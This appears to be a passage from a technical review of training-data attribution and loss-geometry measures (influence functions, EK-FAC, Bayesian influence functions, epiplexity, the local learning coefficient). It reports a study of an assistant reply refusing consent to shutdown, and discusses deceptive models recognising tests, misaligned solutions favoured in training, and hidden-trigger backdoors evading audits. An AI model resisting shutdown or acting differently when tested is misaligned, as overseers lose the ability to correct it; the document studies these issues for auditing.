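Two training runs on the same data usually end at different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat training as drawing one model from a distribution, and study how removing an example would shift the distribution. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of the extra weight ε through every training step. If r is the derivative of the weights with respect to ε, and each step uses all the data with learning rate η, then

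rₜ₊₁ = rₜ − η(Hₜrₜ + ∇ℓₘ)

Once training settles, r stops changing in the curved directions, where it satisfies the classical formula, Hr = −∇ℓₘ. In flat directions there is no curvature to shrink r, so it keeps the value it accumulated during training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that r converges to −H⁺∇ℓₘ plus this leftover part. The pseudo-inverse H⁺ divides by the curvature in curved directions and gives zero in flat ones. The proof assumes, among other things, that the learning rate shrinks over time, training converges to a local minimum, and the example's gradient does not point along a flat direction. In a small regression problem, predictions from the two methods had a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the leftover part had little effect.

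This result covers damping only when the model was trained with weight decay and λ matches it. Weight decay, which many developers use, penalises the squared size of the weights, and this penalty has the same curvature in every direction. When λ equals that curvature, H + λI is the Hessian of the loss that training minimised, including the penalty. Mlodozeniec and colleagues set their damping this way. For any larger λ, the explanation by Bae and colleagues is better, and it is the only one of the two that allows for unfinished training.

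Researchers could also avoid inverting a Hessian by using unrolled differentiation directly. This method does not assume convergence and places few constraints on the architecture, but it needs a record of the training run and a formula that matches the optimiser. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while most developers use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. In one experiment with GPT-2, correcting the formula raised the rank correlation between its estimates and the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73.

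### EK-FAC, one layer at a time

Grosse and colleagues scaled influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters by using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces G with a matrix that is easy to invert. EK-FAC first ignores curvature between layers, so each layer has its own block of G.

Consider a layer that multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to W is then the outer product gaᵀ, in which every entry is one output gradient times one input. The layer's block of G holds the average products of pairs of these entries. (To make this average equal G, researchers calculate g with next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions.) If the inputs and output gradients are statistically independent, the block splits into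 two small matrices:

block ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ggᵀ

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so inverting the two small matrices is enough. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries, while A and S have 10⁶ each.

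The inputs and output gradients are not really independent, so EK-FAC adds a correction. It keeps the main directions (eigenvectors) of A and S but remeasures the average squared gradient along each pairing of a direction from A with one from S. This gives a million numbers for this layer, and EK-FAC adds λ to each one before dividing.

The method depends on the gradient being an outer product, so it covers linear and convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies one matrix at many positions in an image, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, and researchers had to add assumptions about how the positions are related. Transformers raise the same problem because they apply each matrix to every token. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if the tokens were independent, then used the full summed gradients for the correction. A normalisation layer multiplies each feature by its own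 number, so it has no weight matrix to split in this way. For a new kind of layer, researchers have to derive a new approximation or hold the layer's weights fixed and miss any influence that passes through them.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that EK-FAC leaves out normalisation layers and attention. The claim about attention is too strong, because most attention weights are ordinary matrices. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that later work extended K-FAC, the uncorrected version of EK-FAC, to linear layers that share weights across positions, including those in transformers. Grosse and colleagues left attention out for simplicity and used only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters.

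Even with EK-FAC, searching an entire training corpus for one query would take about as much computation as training the model, because it requires a gradient for every sequence. Grosse and colleagues sometimes searched only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses influential texts that are related to the query in meaning but not in wording. Alternatively, they calculated each training gradient once and compared it with many compressed query gradients.

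One of the queries Grosse and colleagues used was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences mostly shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In a model with 52 billion parameters, they shared the reply's theme. The most influential was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave behind a ship's computer, Hal, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues take results like this as a sign that the model was imitating such texts and not planning in any sophisticated way.

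The evidence for that is modest. The reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the influence calculation used the model before fine-tuning, and the search covered only part of the training data. A model could also learn to plan partly from stories about characters who plan. Influence fell almost to zero when a training text contained the key phrases in the opposite order to the query, so a low score does not mean a text is unrelated.

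### Many nearby models instead of one

Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by replacing the single trained model with a probability distribution over weight settings. In their Bayesian influence function (BIF), settings with low loss are more probable. With extra weight ε on example m, the density is proportional to exp(−L(θ) − εℓₘ(θ)), multiplied by a fixed prior π(θ). The average value of f is

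E[f] = ∫ f e^(−L − εℓₘ) π dθ / ∫ e^(−L − εℓₘ) π dθ

Now differentiate with respect to ε at zero. The numerator contributes −E[fℓₘ], because the derivative of the exponential brings down a factor of −ℓₘ. The denominator contributes E[f]E[ℓₘ]. Together they give

dE[f]/dε = −(E[fℓₘ] − E[f]E[ℓₘ]) = −Cov(f, ℓₘ)

The influence of an example is therefore the negative covariance between its loss and f, an identity that does not involve layers. If random changes to the weights tend to raise and lower two losses together, giving one example more weight in training should lower the loss on the other.

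Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, trace the identity to statistical physics, where the fluctuation–dissipation theorem relates a system's response to a small push to its random fluctuations without the push. They illustrate it with a simulated magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. A wall with one small gap divides the grid in two. At some temperatures, a single spin's covariance with the total for its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the total for the other half, so the fluctuations alone were enough to tell which half the spin was in. Near the critical temperature, where alignment spreads across the whole grid, the ratio fell towards 1. The structure that covariances show therefore depends on the chosen temperature, and the BIF requires a similar choice.

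Nobody can average over every possible setting of a large network's weights, and the question is usually about one trained model. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a term that keeps the samples near θ*. To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds noise to ordinary gradient steps:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/2)[β(n/b) Σ ∇ℓₖ(θₜ) + γ(θₜ − θ*)] + √η ξₜ

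The sum runs over a random batch of b training examples, and n/b scales it up to the full dataset. The step size is η, and ξₜ is a fresh standard normal number for each weight. The first term in the brackets pulls the weights towards low loss, with a strength set by the inverse temperature β. The second pulls them back towards the trained model, with a strength set by γ, and the noise stops them from settling.

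The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Run the model on all the training examples and queries of interest and record each loss.
3. Take one SGLD step with a new random batch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then start again from the trained weights to produce further independent chains.
5. For each training example and query, calculate the covariance of their recorded losses and reverse its sign.

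Suppose three samples give losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on a training example, and 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5 on a query. The covariance is 0.05, so the BIF is −0.05, which means that giving the example more weight should lower the query's loss. Kreer and colleagues often use the correlation instead, which is 0.94 here, so that examples whose losses vary a lot do not dominate. They can also record each token's loss separately and use the same run to calculate the influence between every pair of tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, this method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

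The BIF is closely related to the damped influence function. If the loss around θ* is shaped like a bowl, the samples form a Gaussian cloud with covariance matrix (βH + γI)⁻¹. Very near θ*, the two losses are almost linear in the weights, so their covariance is approximately ∇fᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹∇ℓₘ. Reversing the sign and dropping the constant factor 1/β gives the damped influence function with λ = γ/β. The full covariance also has terms for the curvature of the two losses. Kreer and colleagues consider the Gaussian approximation invalid for real neural networks, so this derivation relates the two methods but does not guarantee that their scores will agree.

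The BIF also describes only the average of f. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more across the retrained models. A method that measures only the average would rank that point low.

### What EK-FAC and the BIF each require

| | EK-FAC | BIF |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Curvature at one point, split by layer, describes the response | The samples represent the chosen neighbourhood |
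| Layers | Linear and convolutional | Any differentiable layer |
| Extra memory | Matrices that grow with the square of each layer's width | One number per example per sample |
| Main cost | Fitting the matrices once, then a gradient per training example | Running every example at every sample |
| Error that more computing reduces | Noise in A, S and the correction | Noise in the covariances |
| Error that may remain | The imposed structure is wrong | The sampler explores badly, or β and γ are poorly chosen |

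For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the two eigenvector matrices in EK-FAC have about 285 million entries. The BIF needs two million numbers to record 2,000 samples on 1,000 examples, whatever the width of the network. Both methods also have to hold the model in memory. In a scaling test by Kreer and colleagues, the two methods had the same peak memory use on the largest models.

The two methods' errors are harder to compare. More data will not remove the error caused by EK-FAC's assumption that layers are independent. Better sampling could in principle fix the BIF's error, but the standard guarantees for SGLD may not hold for neural networks, which have many flat directions. Kreer and colleagues also acknowledge that β and γ partly define what they measure, and that no rigorous way to choose them exists yet. Two researchers with perfect samplers could therefore get different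 answers from the same model if they chose different values.

The BIF was also less independent of architecture in practice than in theory. In most of their language-model experiments, Kreer and colleagues varied only the attention weights, though they included the MLP weights in the scaling test. Grosse and colleagues had used the MLP weights and held attention fixed. If two such analyses disagreed, the cause might be the choice of weights rather than the methods. A researcher studying a network without attention would have to choose which weights to vary, or sample all of them.

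### The same function with different readings

Gradient similarity is even simpler and also runs on any architecture. It drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two loss gradients. A model with two weights shows how much such methods can depend on the way a network represents its function.

Let the model be y = abx, with weights a and b. The loss on example i is ½(abxᵢ − tᵢ)², where tᵢ is the target. Suppose the squared inputs sum to 1 and the training loss is lowest when ab = 1. The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (a, b) = (10, 0.1) both give y = x.

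The gradient of the loss on example i is cᵢv, where cᵢ = (abxᵢ − tᵢ)xᵢ and v is the vector (b, a). The number cᵢ depends only on the function, so it is the same at both settings. The vector v is not, and its squared length is a² + b². At the minimum the Hessian is vvᵀ, which has curvature a² + b² along v and zero in the other direction, where a and b change without affecting their product. Apart from its sign, the influence between examples i and j is cᵢcⱼ times a factor that depends on the method:

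| Method | Factor | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact influence, with the pseudo-inverse | (a² + b²)/(a² + b²) | 1 | 1 |
| Damped influence, λ = 1 | (a² + b²)/(a² + b² + 1) | 0.667 | 0.990 |
| Gradient similarity | a² + b² | 2 | 100.01 |

Exact influence is the same whenever the function is the same. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove more generally that exact influence functions are optimal in a sense that does not depend on the coordinates chosen for the weights. Damped influence can differ for the same function because the damping penalty depends on distance in the weights. The BIF's pull towards θ* depends on the same distance, so with β = γ = 1 the BIF's leading term has the same factors as damped influence. Gradient similarity differs by a factor of 50.

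With only one pair of weights, the factor multiplies every score equally and leaves the ranking of examples unchanged. In a larger model, the ranking can change. One example is y = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, where the first pair of weights is (1, 1), the second is (10, 0.1), the two inputs are uncorrelated, and the squares of each input sum to 1. The query depends equally on both inputs. One training example involves only x₁ and has an exact influence of 1.2, while another involves only x₂ and has an exact influence of 1. Damping with λ = 1 changes these to 0.80 and 0.99, which reverses their order. Gradient similarity also reverses the order, giving 2.4 and 100.01.

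Using correlations doesn't solve this either. Exact influence would give both examples a correlation of 0.71 with the query, while the leading term of the BIF would give 0.63 and 0.77. A smaller λ would bring the damped scores closer to the exact ones, but real networks have many nearly flat directions in which small damping produces huge, unreliable values. The pseudo-inverse also needs a cutoff below which it treats curvature as zero, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues set at 10⁻⁴ of the largest curvature. If the second pair of weights were (1,000, 0.001), that cutoff would set the first pair's influence to zero.

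The dependence on weights isn't always a flaw. One small step of gradient descent on the same example changes the slope ab about 50 times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so gradient similarity correctly predicts how the two models would respond to further training. An optimiser that moved every weight by the same amount would reduce the ratio to about 5. The scores therefore reflect both what the model has learned and how its particular weights would learn under a particular optimiser. Even if a method runs on any architecture, its scores can depend on how the network parameterises its function, so different influence scores for two architectures are not enough to show that they compute different things.

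## Information measures and the shape of the loss

An influence score describes how one training example affects a model. Researchers can also use the loss to describe the whole model, by estimating how much information it took from its data or how many nearby weight settings would perform almost as well. Some of these measurements can differ even when two models have identical outputs and therefore identical likelihoods, though it is harder to work out what the difference means.

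### Learning as compression

Any model that predicts data can also compress it, because a sender can encode an outcome to which the model assigns probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. This code length is the model's loss on that outcome, in bits instead of nats.

The sender and receiver can start with identical copies of an untrained model. The sender encodes the first item using the model's probabilities, then trains the model on that item. The receiver decodes the item and trains its copy in the same way, so both have the same model for the second item. The message length is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trains on the item. Information theorists call this prequential coding.

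For example, a simple predictor that has seen k ones in n bits might give the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a one. On the sequence 11111111, it gives the correct bits probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. These multiply to 1/9, so encoding the sequence takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. After all eight bits, the predictor gives a one a probability of 0.9, and encoding the sequence with that fixed probability would take only 1.22 bits. The difference of 1.95 bits estimates how much information the predictor took from the data.

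| Sequence | Bits used while learning | Bits used by the final predictor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11111111 | 3.17 | 1.22 | 1.95 |
| 01010101 | 9.30 | 8.00 | 1.30 |

For a neural network, the difference is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose one network has losses of 8, 5, 4 and 4 bits on successive items, another has losses of 8, 4, 4 and 4 bits, and both final models would have a loss of 4 bits on every item. The areas are 5 and 4 bits, although both networks finish with the same loss.

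The estimate is rough. On the sequence 01010101, for example, the predictor ends where it began, with a probability of 1/2 for each bit, but the area is still 1.30 bits because its probabilities moved away from 1/2 in between. A predictor that could use the previous bit would soon learn the pattern. The information in a sequence therefore depends partly on the predictor.

### Usable information

V-information makes this dependence explicit. Let V be a class of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach on Y without any input, and let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest it can reach when X is the input. The information about Y that V can use in X is

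I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose X is a pair of random bits, and Y is 1 exactly when they differ. Without X, the best possible loss is 1 bit. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, can do no better with X, so the V-information for this class is zero. For small neural networks with a hidden layer, the V-information is 1 bit. Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure in information theory, is 1 bit whichever class is used, because it puts no limits on the predictor.

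Processing the data can also increase V-information, though it can never increase Shannon's mutual information. If someone adds the product of the two bits as a third input, logistic regression can predict Y almost perfectly, and the V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit. In an audit, failing to predict something from a model's outputs or activations therefore shows only that the chosen predictors could not extract it, and a more powerful predictor might succeed.

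### Separating structure from noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the predictor's running time, though they note that one could restrict the class of functions instead. Of all the probabilistic programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected length of the data when encoded with that program. At the minimum, |P| is the epiplexity of the data, and the other term is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a predictor with limited time can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that predictor.

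Random bits have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every outcome. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom number generator also has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. An observer with unlimited time would find the same output simple, because a short program and a short seed produce it.

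Nobody can search through every program, so the researchers train neural networks and use the area under the loss curve to estimate |P|. They acknowledge that this isn't rigorous, partly because the area is the difference between two upper bounds and so may not be an upper bound itself. In a stricter method, a student network trains on data sampled from a teacher, and the researchers add up the divergence between the two networks' predictions at each step. This takes 2 to 10 times as long as the first method. The area was usually several times larger than the stricter estimate, but the two methods often ranked datasets similarly.

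One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell according to its own state and its two neighbours' states. The researchers gave models a random row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. Three rules of almost the same length gave very different results:

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
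|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Barely fell | High | Low |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

In another experiment, they trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. The second order was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on the second order did as well as the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, so choosing a model by its training loss alone would have led to the worse one for that task.

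Higher epiplexity doesn't always mean a better model. With rule 54, epiplexity rose with computing power at first. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that wrote out the intermediate rows became the best predictor, and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this model had learned to run the rule itself, which takes a much shorter program than a collection of approximate patterns. Low epiplexity can therefore mean either that there was little to learn or that the model found a short, exact method.

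Epiplexity also measures only the amount of structure, not what the structure is for. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) studies training on an approximation to epiplexity and reports that an objective that extracts structure does not necessarily make that structure useful. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour has an even harder problem. If a model learned 100 million bits from its data and the behaviour needed 1,000, the behaviour would account for 0.001% of the total, far less than the error in the estimate. The auditor would also need the loss curve from the original training run.

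### The volume of good weight settings

Measuring the local learning coefficient (LLC) requires only the trained weights and some data. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it using the volume of weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. The LLC is the exponent that describes how fast this volume shrinks as ε shrinks.

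With one weight w and a loss of w², the allowed settings run from −√ε to √ε, so the interval has length 2ε^(1/2) and the exponent is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the exponent is 1/4.

| | Loss w² | Loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Length at ε = 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.632 |
| Length at ε = 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Factor by which it shrinks | 10 | 3.16 |
| LLC | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In general, the volume is close to

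V(ε) = c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, halving an already small tolerance means that someone has to specify the weights with about λ more bits. A lower LLC therefore corresponds to a simpler model. If the loss is a bowl that curves in all d directions, λ is d/2, half the number of weights. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing.

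The LLC captures some differences in the shape of the loss that the Hessian misses. A weight with a loss of w⁴ and a weight with no effect on the loss both have zero curvature at the minimum, but the first adds 1/4 to the LLC and the second adds 0.

Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged, though it can change gradient similarity and damped influence. In the model y = abx, for example, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) for (a, b) give the same function, and the LLC is 1/2 at both. The curvature of the loss differs between them, but this affects only the constant c.

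### Two ways to output zero

The LLC can still differ between models that compute the same function. Consider a network with weights a, b and c and two outputs, abx and acx, where the target for both is always zero. If the average of x² is 1, the squared error is

a²b² + a²c² = a²(b² + c²)

The settings (a, b, c) = (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both output zero for every x, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

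Near (0, 1, 0), b² + c² is close to 1, so the loss is roughly a². Keeping it below ε restricts only a, and the allowed settings form a thin slab whose volume is proportional to ε^(1/2). Near (1, 0, 0), a² is close to 1, so the loss is roughly b² + c². Both b and c have to stay small, and the allowed settings form a thin tube with a cross-sectional area of about πε. The exponent of ε is therefore 1/2 for the slab's volume and 1 for the tube's, so making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the slab by a factor of 10 and the tube by a factor of 100.

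The difference comes from how each network produces its zeros. At (0, 1, 0), the shared weight is zero, which makes both outputs zero. At (1, 0, 0), the shared weight is 1, and each output is zero because its own weight is zero.

It also affects what the networks can learn next. Suppose a developer decides that the second output should equal x while the first stays at zero. At (1, 0, 0), gradient descent immediately starts to increase c. At (0, 1, 0), the gradient is exactly zero for all three weights, because changing c has no effect while a is zero, and changing a has no effect on the second output while c is zero. Without some noise, this network would never learn the new task.

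### Programs with reading errors

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, develop the same idea for computer programs. They represent a program as a Turing machine, whose instructions specify what to write, which state to enter and which way to move for each combination of symbol and state. Another machine carries out these instructions, but it has some probability of misreading each entry. Because these probabilities can vary continuously, every ordinary program is a point in a smooth space of noisy programs, and the loss has a shape around that point.

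The proof relates this shape to the errors that change the program's answer. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways a single misreading of entry i can make the answer to input x wrong. The researchers replace the loss with a simpler polynomial that has the same LLC. Half of its second derivative for entries i and j is the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs. This average is large when misreading entry i and misreading entry j cause wrong answers on the same inputs, and it is zero when misreading one of them never causes a wrong answer.

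One example is a program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It runs for two steps on each of the six strings of one or two letters. Of the 30 ways to change a single entry, 24 never affect an answer on their own. Two combinations of the other six cancel, which leaves four directions with any curvature. One of these corresponds to changing the instruction that keeps the program in its accepting state after it finds an A.

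Two programs can make the same predictions but have differently shaped losses, and Bayesian inference can then favour one over the other. With n data points, the probability near an exact solution is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), where λ is the solution's LLC, so the solution with the lower LLC eventually dominates. In the two-output network, the ratio of the probability near (0, 1, 0) to the probability near (1, 0, 0) grows in proportion to √n. Ignoring constants, this is a factor of 1,000 after a million data points.

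The result assumes a fixed number of steps, a finite set of inputs, yes-or-no answers that depend only on the input, and at least one program that answers every input correctly. Murfet and Troiani also add a little noise so that no probability is exactly 0 or 1. More importantly, the shape of the loss depends on the machine that runs the program. If that machine used a lookup table to skip part of the computation, the loss would not reflect the skipped part. They say their way of turning programs into a smooth space has a deeper connection to the program's structure, which most other ways would lack.

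For neural networks, they offer this connection as a hypothesis. The two-output example shows that equal functions can have different LLCs, but not that the shape of the loss around a large language model corresponds to anything a person would recognise as an algorithm.

### Estimating the exponent

For most large networks, nobody knows how to calculate the LLC exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights near the trained setting w* and measuring how much the loss rises:

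λ̂ = nβ (average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*))

The samples come from SGLD, the noisy gradient descent also used for Bayesian influence functions. Their density is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where n is the number of data points, β is the inverse temperature and γ is the strength of the pull towards w*.

Without the pull, the formula gives the right answer in simple cases. If the loss is w², the samples' average loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

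The pull can distort the estimate badly. In a direction where the loss is quadratic with curvature h, the estimate becomes

½ · h / (h + γ/(nβ))

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses γ = 300 and nβ = 30 for large language models, so γ/(nβ) is 10. With these settings, the estimated LLC for a loss of w² is 0.08 instead of 0.5. The estimate also depends on the choice of coordinates, whereas the true LLC is attractive because it does not. For y = abx, the estimate is 0.08 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 0.45 at (10, 0.1), although the true value is 0.5 at both.

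A weaker pull can let the samples reach other minima. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) advises choosing γ so that the samples cover the volume around the minimum without reaching others nearby. In the two-output network, the LLC at (1, 0, 0) is 1, but a neighbourhood wide enough to include settings with a = 0 would give 1/2, because the larger volume near those settings dominates as ε shrinks.

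Urdshals and colleagues report that the estimated LLC also depends on the inverse temperature β, although in principle it should not. The theoretically recommended value, β = 1/log n, did not give them stable estimates. If w* is not a minimum, the samples may have a lower loss than w*, which makes the estimated LLC negative.

It is also unclear how long the sampling has to run. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a rival way to measure local volume and states that SGLD needs many passes through the data to converge. Urdshals and colleagues used four chains of only 100 or 200 steps, with 32 sequences per step. Even so, one estimate for a model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end data-centre chip.

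The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. Mathematicians know the true LLC of these networks, and Lau and colleagues found the estimates accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. No such check exists for transformers. Urdshals and colleagues obtained values in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters and described these values as unrealistic. The pull towards w* may partly explain this, since it nearly eliminates the contribution of any direction with low curvature.

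### Does a lower LLC mean a more compressible model?

Compression offers an indirect way to check the estimates. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a sender can describe a model and then use it to encode n data points, at a cost that exceeds the best possible code by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded amount

For an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which gives the classical result. The theorem assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly. The researchers call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

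They then argue less formally that a model with a lower LLC should tolerate coarser rounding of its weights. If the good settings fill a large volume, a widely spaced grid is more likely to have a point among them. They predict that each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits, where ε is the allowed rise in loss.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data in the same order. They used checkpoints from between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training, for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every weight to an evenly spaced grid and found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. In each model, the fineness of this grid rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC over a range of checkpoints. The linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

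This is weaker evidence than the R² values suggest. The researchers left some checkpoints out of the fits. In most of these models, the LLC and the required fineness both rise during training, so anything else that rises steadily would correlate with both. The researchers note that plotting the fineness against the training step gives similar curves.

The numbers do not fit the predicted formula either. With an LLC of 300, 6.9 billion weights and an allowed rise of 0.5, the formula gives about 0.00000004 bits per weight. Unknown constants could increase the total, but raising the LLC by 100 should still add only about 0.00000001 bits per weight, too little to show on the grid. The experiment therefore supports a correlation between the estimated LLC and compressibility, but not the formula meant to explain it.

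Other kinds of compression gave less consistent results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC were mostly harder to compress, but the relationship levelled off late in the training of the largest model. When they removed attention heads at random, the loss changed too erratically for a comparison.

An earlier experiment by Lau and colleagues avoids some of the confusion with training time. They trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most of the training losses fell to almost zero, so they did not distinguish the models, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images.

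### From different geometry to misalignment

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to argue that behavioural tests cannot guarantee safety, because models that perform equally well in training can have different internal structures. Since developers shape a model's behaviour mainly by choosing its training data, they need to know which internal structures that data produces.

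The paper also describes how training could go wrong even if the data specify the right behaviour perfectly. For a solution with loss ℓ and LLC λ, the Bayesian cost of choosing it is approximately nℓ + λ log n. Suppose one solution is simple but misaligned, and another is aligned, with a lower loss but a higher LLC. Bayesian inference prefers the misaligned one as long as

n / log n < (difference in LLC) / (difference in loss)

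If the aligned solution's loss is 0.001 lower and its LLC is 100 higher, the right-hand side is 100,000, and the misaligned solution is favored until there are about 1.4 million data points.

The calculation is valid, but it assumes that the simple solution is the misaligned one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this is plausible because human values are complicated and shortcuts are often simpler. The opposite is also plausible, because a deceptive model may need extra machinery to recognise when someone is testing it. In an experiment with small transformers that they cite, the solution with the lower LLC generalised, and the model later moved to a more complex solution that memorised its training tasks. Neither a low nor a high LLC is therefore a sign of misalignment.

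The theory also concerns Bayesian inference, while developers train models with gradient descent. The small-transformer experiment suggests that the two can behave similarly, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent does not always find the solutions that Bayesian inference prefers. They also respond to the objection that trial and error may be enough to align AI systems by pointing out that steam engines became safe at high pressures only once engineers understood thermodynamics. This comparison is a good reason to want some theory of how models generalise, but it does not support the LLC in particular as the quantity to measure.

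Networks with equal LLCs can also pose quite different risks. In the two-output network, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both output zero and both have an LLC of 1/2. If further training makes *a* slightly positive, the first network starts to produce the first output and the other starts to produce the second, which matters if only the second output is harmful. Susceptibilities, which Elliott and Murfet use to relate individual components to patterns in the data, might distinguish such cases better than a single number for the whole model.

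Rare behaviour causes a further problem in practice. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a hidden trigger, and a weight w affects the loss only on those prompts, where it adds w². The average loss is then 0.000001w². The weight still contributes exactly 1/2 to the true LLC, but at the settings used for Pythia it would add only about 0.0000001 to the estimate. An auditor could measure the LLC on triggered prompts alone, but would first have to find the trigger.

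## Retraining tests of influence estimates

An influence score predicts how a model would change if its training data changed. The strongest check is to change the data, train the model again and compare the result with the prediction. Inspecting the highest-ranked examples gives much weaker evidence, because examples can look relevant without having influenced the model. For instance, a search for images similar to a photograph of a terrier would find training photographs of terriers whether or not the model had learned anything from them.

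Retraining measures how data affect a model's behaviour but doesn't show what the model learned from them. Suppose that removing every sentence containing "himself" makes a model stop preferring "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself". The model needed those sentences, but retraining would give the same result whether it had used them to learn a rule that matches a pronoun to its subject or had only learned that "himself" often appears near "boy".

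### The linear datamodelling score

Removing one example at a time would require a training run for each, and random differences between runs can easily hide the effect of a single example. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) avoids both problems by changing many examples at once:

1. Estimate the influence of every training example on the loss for a query.
2. Draw random subsets of the training data and train a new model on each.
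3. For each subset, add up the influences of the examples in it to get a predicted total.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted totals and the losses of the retrained models.

For example, suppose four training examples, A to D, have influences of −0.4, −0.1, 0 and 0.2 on a query's loss.

| Subset | Predicted total | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| A, D | −0.2 | 1.4 |
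| B, C | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| C, D | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The prediction gets the order right except for the middle two subsets, so the rank correlation is 0.8. A perfect score is 1, and random guesses average 0. Only the order counts, so a method can score well even if it gets the size of every effect wrong. Adding up influences also ignores redundancy. If A and B provide the same information, removing either one might change nothing, while removing both harms the model a lot.

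The usual LDS ranks the subsets for each query, as in this example, and then averages over queries. The formula that Kreer and colleagues give for their tests of the Bayesian influence function (BIF) instead ranks the queries within each retrained model and then averages over models. This makes it easier for a method to pass for the wrong reason. If one query has a loss near 3 in every retrained model and another has a loss near 1, a method can order them correctly by giving the first query higher totals, even if it has picked out the wrong training examples.

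### The BIF on images and on text

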